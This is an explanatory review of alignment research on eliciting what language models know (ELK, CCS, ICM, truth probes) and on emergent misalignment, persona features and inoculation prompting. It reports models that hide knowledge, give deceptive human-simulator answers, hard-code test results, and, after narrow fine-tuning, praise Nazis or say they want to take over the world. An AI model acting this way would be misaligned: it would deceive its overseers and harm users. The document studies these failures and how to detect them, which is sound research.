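*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere, so the developers would like to ask it what happened.

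They add a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal state, and train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator translates the predictor's representation of the diamond's location into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. People are right in simple situations, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. Their answers differ once a plan is clever enough to fool the viewer.

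The argument doesn't show that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a network would learn to translate, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on. But they want a method that works in the worst case, and they reject this one because it might fail.

More labels of the same kind can't separate the two reporters, so developers would also have to reward something else. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator answers from the video and the actions alone, so tampering that people can't detect doesn't change its answers, whereas a translator's answers change with the predictor's internal state. ARC's counterexample is a simulator that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit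 the video, then answers as if that world were real. This makes its answers vary a great deal without making them more honest.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to replace labels with the logical constraint that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps.

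1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Without this step, the most obvious difference between the two texts would be the last word.
4. Train a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the text is true, by making the following loss as small as possible.

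Loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, which the second term penalizes. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25. The loss is the same if the probe labels every truth false and every falsehood true, so Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and reported the better result.

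They tested six models on ten datasets, with equal numbers of each answer. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. On the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for a calibrated prompt and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. It closed about a quarter of the gap between prompting and supervised probing. Principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method that finds the direction along which data vary most, scored 70.1% when applied to the differences between paired activations.

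In another test, Burns and colleagues opened the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. One model's prompted accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe's accuracy stayed high at 83.8%. Opening with correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the output, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. The result is therefore limited evidence that a probe can read what a model represents when its output is wrong, and they did not test any model that was actively lying.

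### Consistency is not specific to truth

CCS assumes that few features other than truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no property of a question is consistent in this way. For example, a probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when the question contains an even number of letters, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it. Which feature a probe learns depends on which are most prominent in the activations, and truth isn't guaranteed to be one of them.

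In their first experiment, the task was to decide whether film reviews were positive, and each prompt ended with a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed". PCA and a standard clustering method sorted the prompts by the random word, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many CCS runs learned the random word perfectly and others didn't, although the runs differed only in the probe's starting values.

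A second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then attributed a randomly chosen opinion of the review to her. All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it never gave her answer to the question. Nearly half of the CCS probes still predicted what she would say about companies, while remaining accurate on other topics. The other methods mostly gave the right answer.

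The experiments with Alice resemble the human simulator, since the probe tracks somebody's belief and not the fact. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to last, because features for what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe make it easier to predict text from the internet. Each of those sets of beliefs is also roughly consistent, so adding consistency requirements may not help. They acknowledge that the probe in the second experiment may not have tracked a belief, but only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

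*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes fixing step 3 by grouping similar pairs of activations and normalizing each group separately, to reduce the influence of a distracting feature. This fix made no appreciable difference in a later test with a planted opinion.

### Internal coherence maximization

At Anthropic, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, responded to this objection with a stronger requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that the model itself finds easy to predict from one another. The score for a labelled dataset D is

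U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D), the mutual predictability, is the sum over all examples of the log probability the model gives to an example's label when it sees every other example with its label. I(D) counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, for instance when two different answers to the same sum are both marked correct. The weight α usually starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four statements: "lying is more harmless than honesty", "honesty is more harmless than lying", "hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code", and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Logically, one statement in each pair must be true and the other false, which still allows four labellings. A model with a concept of harmlessness can easily predict the second and fourth statements from each other, so the labelling that marks those two true and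 the others false scores highest.

Checking every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM uses a search. It starts with about eight examples labelled at random. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model considers most likely given the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradictions. If the score rises, ICM keeps the change. If the score falls, ICM keeps the change with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in score and the temperature T starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 21% chance at the thousandth. Accepting such changes early on keeps the search from settling on the first coherent labelling it finds. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately.

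The researchers then prompted or fine-tuned the model with the labels it had produced. The table gives fine-tuning results for Llama models, with the best CCS probe for comparison.

| Task | ICM labels | Other labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (ground truth) | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (ground truth) | 63.0% |
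| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers) | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (ground truth) | – |

The last task was meant to be one where models are much better than people. Five annotators averaged 60% on 100 test pairs, against 80% for ICM. With only 100 pairs, the human figure could easily be off by five points or more, but that wouldn't account for the 20-point difference. The model was less accurate with human labels on 48 training pairs as examples in the prompt than with its own labels.

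The second row is the most relevant to the human simulator. Its questions exploit common misconceptions, and the most coherent labelling was close to the truth rather than to popular belief. That is encouraging, but people have presumably corrected many of these misconceptions in print, and the model will have been trained on the corrections. The result is therefore weaker evidence about questions that everyone gets wrong.

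In another experiment that bears directly on the pointing view, Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Prompting with ICM's labels worked substantially better. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own idea of correctness. If so, a label's usefulness depends partly on how clearly it indicates something the model already represents, which accuracy alone doesn't measure.

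#### The poem test

The researchers also built a task that ICM was sure to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. The model had to judge which poem was better, and the "correct" answer was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance.

The model no doubt represents whether a poem mentions the sun, but it had no reason to connect this with the question, because its own idea of a good poem is different. A few labelled pairs would probably have been enough to make the connection. Many standards that developers care about resemble the taste for sun poems, including a company's content policy and any rule on which reasonable people differ. Label-free methods can help with such standards only after someone has written them down, and Wen and colleagues suggest combining ICM with written principles.

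#### ICM on Claude Sonnet 4

In a larger trial, the researchers had the pretrained Claude Sonnet 4 label 5,000 pairs of replies using the description "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and trained a reward model on those labels. They trained a second reward model on production-grade human labels, then used each reward model to train an assistant. A production reward model built on Claude Opus 4 rated the two assistants about equal on average. The assistant trained with the unsupervised labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and coding. Because these ratings came from a reward model, they would not reveal any blind spot it shared with the two assistants.

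When tested directly on a standard benchmark, the unsupervised reward model did worse on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels, but it beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%. A team that can collect only a few hundred careful labels may therefore get more from ICM than from the labels, but thousands of good labels still work better with a strong model.

The trial also gives some reason to suspect that Anthropic's later automated study failed to elicit knowledge Claude Sonnet 4 already had, because ICM got a usable notion of helpfulness from the same model without labels. However, the two studies used different data.

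### Probes trained on trusted examples

A supervised probe needs labels, but it can be trained on examples that are easy to label, and training it leaves the model unchanged. The simplest kind subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, then scores a new statement by how far its activation lies in the resulting direction. Logistic regression, which is also common, finds the weights that best predict the labels. Testing whether such a probe tracks truth or only the model's output requires a model that represents the right answer but gives a wrong one.

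Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of twelve datasets. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained probes on the easiest questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on the hardest questions with "Bob". This mimics a situation in which a developer can verify only simple answers and the model is honest in those cases.

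A probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing). The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached 0.79. That is about 75% of the way from 0.53, the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, to the ceiling of 0.87. Most probes therefore tracked what the model represented rather than what it output, on questions harder than any in their training.

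Probes on middle layers tended to track the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Alice's answers are both true and what the model will say, so a probe trained on her labels could learn to track either. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer where a probe performs nearly as well on the training task as the best layer's probe.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers gave it only Alice's easy examples, and 15% when they gave it all the data. The main attraction of an unsupervised method is that it can, in principle, learn from unlabelled data of any difficulty. But here CCS did best with data that someone had already chosen as trustworthy, and a team with such data might as well use the labels. One advantage of CCS was that its probes rarely switched to following the output, so a good score on the easy examples was a better guide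 to the score on the hard ones.

The quirky models are easier to read than a deceptive AI would be. They learned their mistakes in a brief fine-tuning with an obvious trigger word, and nothing in their training rewarded hiding information from a probe. More extensive training also made the truth somewhat harder to read. The best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% when fine-tuning adjusted all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on.

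Other researchers now train systems to answer questions about activations, not just score them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a separate decoder to interpret a model's activations. It proposes instead to train a second persona inside the model, with access to the model's internal state. These systems could be much more informative than a yes-or-no probe. But they are also close to the reporter in ARC's thought experiment, and any that learns from questions people can answer faces the same ambiguity.

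### Three conditions that ordinary benchmarks leave out

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that most of these results come from unusually convenient datasets, where truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are equally common, and the model can answer every question. They built datasets that lack each of these conveniences and used them to test prompts and probes on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

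The prompting methods included bootstrapping, in which the model labels some examples, is given those labels in its next prompt, and labels again. Earlier work had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's, with much less compute. The probes included CCS, PCA and an easy-to-hard probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The researchers also tried combining CCS with easy labels and taking a weighted vote among many probes.

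#### Salient features

The task in the first dataset is to identify which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem is correct. In one version, the prompt adds that a professor gave the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution instead left most methods within 5 points of their original accuracy, and changing its tense left most within 2. This is probably because a professor's opinion is more prominent in the model's activations than punctuation or tense, though the researchers offer this as a hypothesis and did not measure prominence separately.

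Wording the question clearly didn't solve the problem. Each method labeled statements by politicians and other public figures twice, once with a prompt about whether the statement was left-wing and once with a prompt about whether it was factually correct. Both times, every method except the votes among PCA probes gave labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. On a set of online comments, with a prompt about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity at least as well as explicitness. A developer who used such a system to identify false political claims would get a list sorted largely by party.

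#### Imbalanced training sets

Nobody knows the balance of true and false in an unlabelled dataset, and for many safety tasks it will be far from even. For instance, most code that an AI agent writes is harmless. On the mathematics problems, CCS and PCA got significantly worse when every training example was a correct solution, but did as well as before, or better, when every example was incorrect. The researchers call the second result surprising, since subtracting the averages should remove the information about truth in both cases.

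The more practical test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which ended by running a malicious program. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. It wasn't trained on the commands, so their imbalance couldn't affect it. The probe's direction was learned from comparing numbers, yet it helps detect malware, which seems to support the idea that a model has one general notion of truth.

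There are two reasons not to rely on the 0.87. First, the same probe scored only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model, where CCS scored 0.75 with balanced data, so the probe trained on easy labels missed a signal that was available. Second, the researchers report in an appendix that a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the dataset's safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so part of any method's score may come from recognizing the weaker model's commands.

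#### Impossible tasks

Some questions have no answer that the model could know. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and middling scores to the political claims. They measured this with

Relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

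Var(G) and Var(P) are the variances of the scores on mathematics and on politics, and μ_G and μ_P are the averages. The result is 1 if every political claim gets the average mathematics score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have identical distributions.

All the methods tested scored below 0.6, including some that separated correct from incorrect mathematics with an AUROC above 0.8. If the two datasets have the same average score, a value of 0.6 means that the political scores are spread about 80% as widely as the mathematical ones. These methods therefore gave claims about the right to bear arms scores nearly as extreme as those for arithmetic. A method can also get a low value by scoring one whole dataset higher than the other, as CCS did. The researchers concede that using such different kinds of text makes the test somewhat unrealistic.

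#### What the tests leave open

The combined methods and the votes sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. The test conditions were also fairly favorable, because two steps required ground truth. The researchers chose the layer for the probes using CCS accuracy on the unmodified mathematics problems, and they used the correct labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe meant "true".

Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, any weak-to-strong method, or ICM itself. They also excluded AIs that deliberately interfere with elicitation. ICM might be more robust, since it requires labels to be mutually predictable as well as consistent. But a professor's opinions and a speaker's party are also easy for a model to predict, so there is no strong reason to expect this. Running ICM on these datasets would be useful, and easy because the code and data are published.

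### Choosing between prompts, probes and fine-tuning

A team will usually want to start with prompts, which take little effort and need no access to the model's internals. But a bad result from one prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept. Without examples in the prompt, the Llama base models judged mathematics solutions with 48% accuracy and misconceptions with about 60%. After training on their own ICM labels, they reached 77% and 91%. A team should try several wordings and let the model label its own examples before concluding that it lacks the concept.

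Prompting can sometimes elicit knowledge that a model is hiding. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. Methods that used only the model's outputs and methods that read its activations both recovered the word. Hiding one word is a very limited form of deception, but the result is a reason to try the cheaper output-only methods before hiring people to study activations.

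Probes are most useful when a team has reason to distrust the output, or wants to screen every output with little compute. The evidence favours training them on a middle layer's activations, using easy examples whose labels the team trusts. A probe can be useful even if it is less accurate than the existing reviewers. If a reviewer misses 20% of false answers and a probe misses 30%, the two together miss 6% if their errors are independent. But a probe that has learned what reviewers believe would repeat their mistakes and add almost nothing. Teams should therefore measure both a probe's accuracy and how much its errors overlap with the reviewers'.

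Fine-tuning makes sense when the model's behaviour has to change, or when the team needs a reward model. It produced the best label-free results in the experiments above, but nobody has yet run it on the tests that prompts and probes failed. It is also harder to undo than a probe, which a team can discard. A model fine-tuned on labels for "sounds like the professor" will carry that preference into its later behaviour. It is therefore sensible to use a prompt or a probe to find out which concept the method picks up before fine-tuning.

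### Noticing a silent failure

Canavan and colleagues warn that an unsupervised method can fail silently. Developers would use such a method where there are no correct labels, so they wouldn't see in ordinary operation that it had found the wrong concept. Their example is a system meant to detect AIs breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If it sorts cases by some other feature, it will still return confident and orderly scores.

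The most useful check that works without ground truth is to plant a feature, as Farquhar and colleagues did. A team adds an irrelevant detail to a random half of its prompts and measures how often the method's answers match the detail's presence. A method that tracks truth should match about half the time. With 400 questions, chance alone would rarely move the figure more than 5 points from 50%, so a 60% match would be a clear warning. A planted opinion is harder to interpret than a planted word, because a model may reasonably treat an expert's view as evidence.

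A team can also repeat the method with different starting values and different wordings. If the answers change substantially, at least some of the runs have found something other than truth. Agreement is less informative, because the runs can settle on the same wrong feature. This happened with CCS when the prompts gave Alice's opinion outright, whereas with the random words the runs had split into two groups.

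The team can also test the method on questions with no right answer. If its confidence scores are as high on these as on arithmetic, nobody should use those scores to decide what to review. Another useful check is to retrain the method on deliberately uneven samples. The team won't know the exact proportions, but it can add examples that are certainly harmless and see whether the ranking of the others changes.

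Mallen and colleagues tested an alarm that could run during deployment. They recorded how probes at every layer scored Alice's easy questions, and flagged any new question whose pattern of scores was unusual. The method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without any examples of Bob in training. False alarms could still be a problem. Suppose the threshold catches 90% of untruthful answers and wrongly flags 10% of truthful ones. If 1% of answers are untruthful, only one flag in twelve is correct, so the team needs enough reviewers to handle eleven false alarms for every untruthful answer caught.

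All these checks depend on someone guessing what might go wrong. A team that has never thought of political leaning as a rival to truth won't plant it, and the most dangerous features are the ones people can't see in the data. Some money should therefore go to correct labels from the real task, even if each one is expensive. Expert labels on a hundred randomly chosen cases give an accuracy estimate to within about 10 percentage points. The labels are more useful on cases where the elicited answer differs from what an ordinary reviewer would say, because that is where a direct translator and a human simulator give different answers.

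## Checking which trait a training signal selected

Developers can measure how often a model answers correctly by collecting some expert labels and counting the errors. Character is harder to score because they want an assistant to be honest or careful in situations that nobody has listed in advance. The pointing view predicts that if pretraining has already taught a model many personas, training on one narrow behaviour could move it from one persona to another and so change how it behaves in situations unrelated to the training data.

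### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or said it wanted to take over the world when asked questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

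The most informative control kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a harmless reason, such as teaching a class. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the broad change did not appear with this version or with secure code. The flawed code was therefore not enough to cause the change by itself. The change seems to depend on what writing the code implied about the assistant.

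The effect varies greatly between models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, had both complete 240 sentences, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The DeepSeek-V3.1 copy trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about going after the friend with a gun. Comparing the two copies controls for the general damage that any fine-tuning can do.

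| Model | Effect of training on insecure code |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Betley and colleagues) | 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions, 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion parameters | Alignment score 3.1 and 4.4 points lower than the secure-code copy in two runs |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.0 and 1.2 points lower |
| Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, Qwen3-30B-Base | Significant in one run of two |
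| Seven other open models, 4 to 120 billion parameters | No significant effect |

Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting, so 6% is the fairer figure for GPT-4o.

Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect only in open models above 200 billion parameters, but that threshold is probably specific to the insecure-code data. They cite an earlier study in which Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice, and never after training on insecure code. Finding no misalignment after training on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that training on another won't cause it.

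They also saved copies of the models during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding skill by step 8 of 40, after about 1,000 examples, and its broader behaviour had not yet changed significantly. Across the seven runs that showed the effect, the average was also 93%, so stopping early usually avoided the problem with little loss of skill. These results are mixed for the pointing view, because a model can evidently learn the skill without the trait, but selecting the trait took far more than a handful of examples.

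### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from pretraining text, and used it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

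1. They measured how active each feature was, in both versions, on questions that bring out the misaligned behaviour.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each of these features to the original model's activations to see whether it began to misbehave. For the strongest ones, they also subtracted the feature from the misaligned models to see whether those recovered.
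4. They read the passages of text on which the remaining features were most active.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on user prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards by giving it a role to play. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features they kept correspond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

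A further experiment used reinforcement learning, where each reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example. Rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers in one narrow field still made it broadly misaligned in many cases. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training may be drawing on a representation the model already has. Some of the trained models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

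Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding one of these features to an aligned model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

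Wang and colleagues found that different datasets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, none of which matched any single feature. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violating privacy, and models trained on bad advice gave more harmful advice. The idea that training selects a single evil character is therefore too simple. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that persona selection doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be, or whether that persona accounts for everything the model does. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a partly rival account, in which fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent personas.

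The training method can also affect which trait is selected. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model in which insecure code activated the misaligned persona when researchers trained a small add-on to the weights, but not when they adjusted all the weights on the same data. It also discusses an experiment in which steering a model away from the persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. That experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and a single run per condition, so the result may not replicate, but it is still a reason not to suppress a suspicious feature during training without testing the effect.

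### Why the stated reason changes what a model learns

Marks and colleagues explain the effect with their persona selection model, which appeared in February 2026. In this model, training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. Someone who puts vulnerabilities into code is probably malicious, careless or joking if nobody asked for them, but probably just being helpful if they were requested for a class.

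A toy calculation shows why it matters whether the user asked for the flaw. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious, and that a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to insert a flaw unasked. After three examples of unrequested flaws, the odds are even, and after six they are 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is malicious. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so no number of examples would change the odds. Real training is much slower than this, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't fully support the strict claim that fine-tuning amounts to Bayesian updating.

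The same mechanism can help developers. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a model trained to be helpful but not safe and fine-tuned it on two narrow kinds of safety problem, harassment and illegal activity. The model improved across general safety categories, including ones they had removed from the training data. The examples also affected the model's ethical outlook. After narrow training on examples that judged acts by their consequences, it agreed more with consequentialist beliefs than with duty-based ones.

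#### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting deliberately changes the stated reason. Developers who must train on data containing an unwanted behaviour add an instruction that asks for the behaviour, then omit it when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals.

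They also tested three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts prevented most of the broad misalignment, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. One dataset expressed only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and contained no harmful answers. Data that would pass an ordinary safety filter can therefore select a bad persona.

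The instruction has to describe the behaviour, since a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the flaws in the code had no effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that an accurate description makes the training answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere. To test this, they first taught a Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish. The same method worked less well with an assistant called Alice, who writes in capitals. The Bob result fits the pointing view, since the name could stand for the trait once the model had learned the association.

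Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, present the technique as an alternative to better oversight. They trained a small Qwen model entirely on code that passed a test by hard-coding the expected result. They tried four wordings of a training prompt requesting such code, and with two of them the model wrote correct solutions more often after training than before.

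Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the bad behaviour in the model before it is trained. In four of five cases, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with how well it protected against the behaviour, at 0.57 or more. In the fifth, none of the instructions produced the behaviour, so they could not be ranked this way. Small changes of wording can also matter. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

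Inoculation can save a team the work of repairing a flawed training signal before using it. But an overseer still has to find out what is wrong with the data before anyone can write the instruction. The instruction can sometimes be vague. Tan and colleagues' inoculation against a hidden trigger worked when it mentioned "an unusual token" without naming it, but not when it left out the trigger altogether.

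### Misalignment that depends on context

The control with a harmless reason appeared aligned in the original experiment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested it again on GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment*, using questions altered to resemble the training prompts, and found significant misalignment. The model had learned the trait despite the harmless reason, which had tied the trait to a context that the earlier test questions left out.

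They found the same pattern with other remedies. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. None of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but 8.7% were when the question "Hey I feel bored" mentioned a fishing trip. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and helpful chat. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

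A team should therefore take less comfort from a quick repair. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated GPT-4o's misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained their misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of good chat after the insecure code. The models passed the standard test but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from coding. A few hundred good examples can bring back the ordinary Assistant without removing the other persona.

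Inoculation has the same weakness. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write secure code", which is opposite in meaning to the training data, could still bring out misalignment in an inoculated model. Dubiński and colleagues found less of this misalignment when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning, but some remained. The remedies may still be worth using, since they also lower the rate of misalignment when cues are present.

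### Running the check

Suppose a team trains an assistant on answers that raters preferred. The labels might select "honest expert", but they might equally select "someone who wants to please". Both traits would lead to similar answers to the raters' questions. The answers should differ when the assistant has made a mistake that nobody has noticed, so a test to distinguish the traits has to include such cases.

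1. **Train narrowly.** Fine-tune one copy of the model on the signal and another on matched data without the suspect behaviour. Train a third on the original answers with a different stated reason. Use the same training method as in the real system, run each version with several random seeds, and save copies along the way.
2. **Test broadly.** Write the questions before seeing any answers, and choose subjects far from the training data. If none of 800 independent answers is misaligned, the true rate on such questions is probably below about 0.4%. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because automated graders disagree. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, agreement between two of them was only moderate.
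3. **Compare internal features before and after.** Follow the procedure Wang and colleagues used, or use probes for a few named traits if no sparse autoencoder is available. Measure the features on the training data as well as on the test questions. Wang and colleagues found the main persona features among the top 100 this way, without using any questions about misalignment.
4. **Vary the context.** Repeat the broad questions with the subject, format and stated reason of the training data, and with instructions that mean the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that suppressed behaviour returns more strongly when a prompt's activations are closer to those of the inoculation context. Activations predicted this better than the wording did, so a team can use them to choose which prompts to try first.
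5. **Repeat after every later stage of training.** A later stage can hide the trait from the standard questions, so the fourth step matters most here.

The internal comparison is most useful when the behaviour still looks normal. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature rise substantially with only 5% bad data, but misaligned answers appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A team that sees such a rise should look harder for contexts that bring out the trait, and hold off adding more data of the same kind. However, they concede that their case was easy, because they already knew what the bad behaviour looked like and the fine-tuning was brief. After months of training, the old features may no longer describe the model well.

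### Understanding a value without being governed by it

One objection predates language models and comes from the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment. Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* sums it up in its title. People have to give an AI its goals while their own understanding of human values is incomplete. A more capable version may later understand exactly what they meant, but it will still pursue the goals it has, because knowing what somebody wanted doesn't by itself motivate an AI to provide it.

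Defenders of the pointing view can reply that a language model has human concepts before developers train its behaviour, and that this training selects dispositions as well as knowledge. In the persona account, a character has motives, and a model that learns to play an honest assistant learns to act honestly in that role.

Emergent misalignment supports the reply. The GPT-4o model trained on poisonous fish recipes did as well as the original on a standard test of truthfulness but behaved badly when the sea was mentioned. When Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona feature, GPT-4o recommended more illegal acts without making more factual errors. In both cases, the model's dispositions changed while its knowledge seemed to stay the same. Del Pinal and colleagues showed that narrow training can also improve dispositions.

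The same results also support the objection's premise. If a model can keep its knowledge of right and wrong while its conduct changes, finding the concept of honesty with a probe is little evidence that the model will be honest. Having the concept makes it possible to select the disposition easily, but someone still has to check which disposition training selected.

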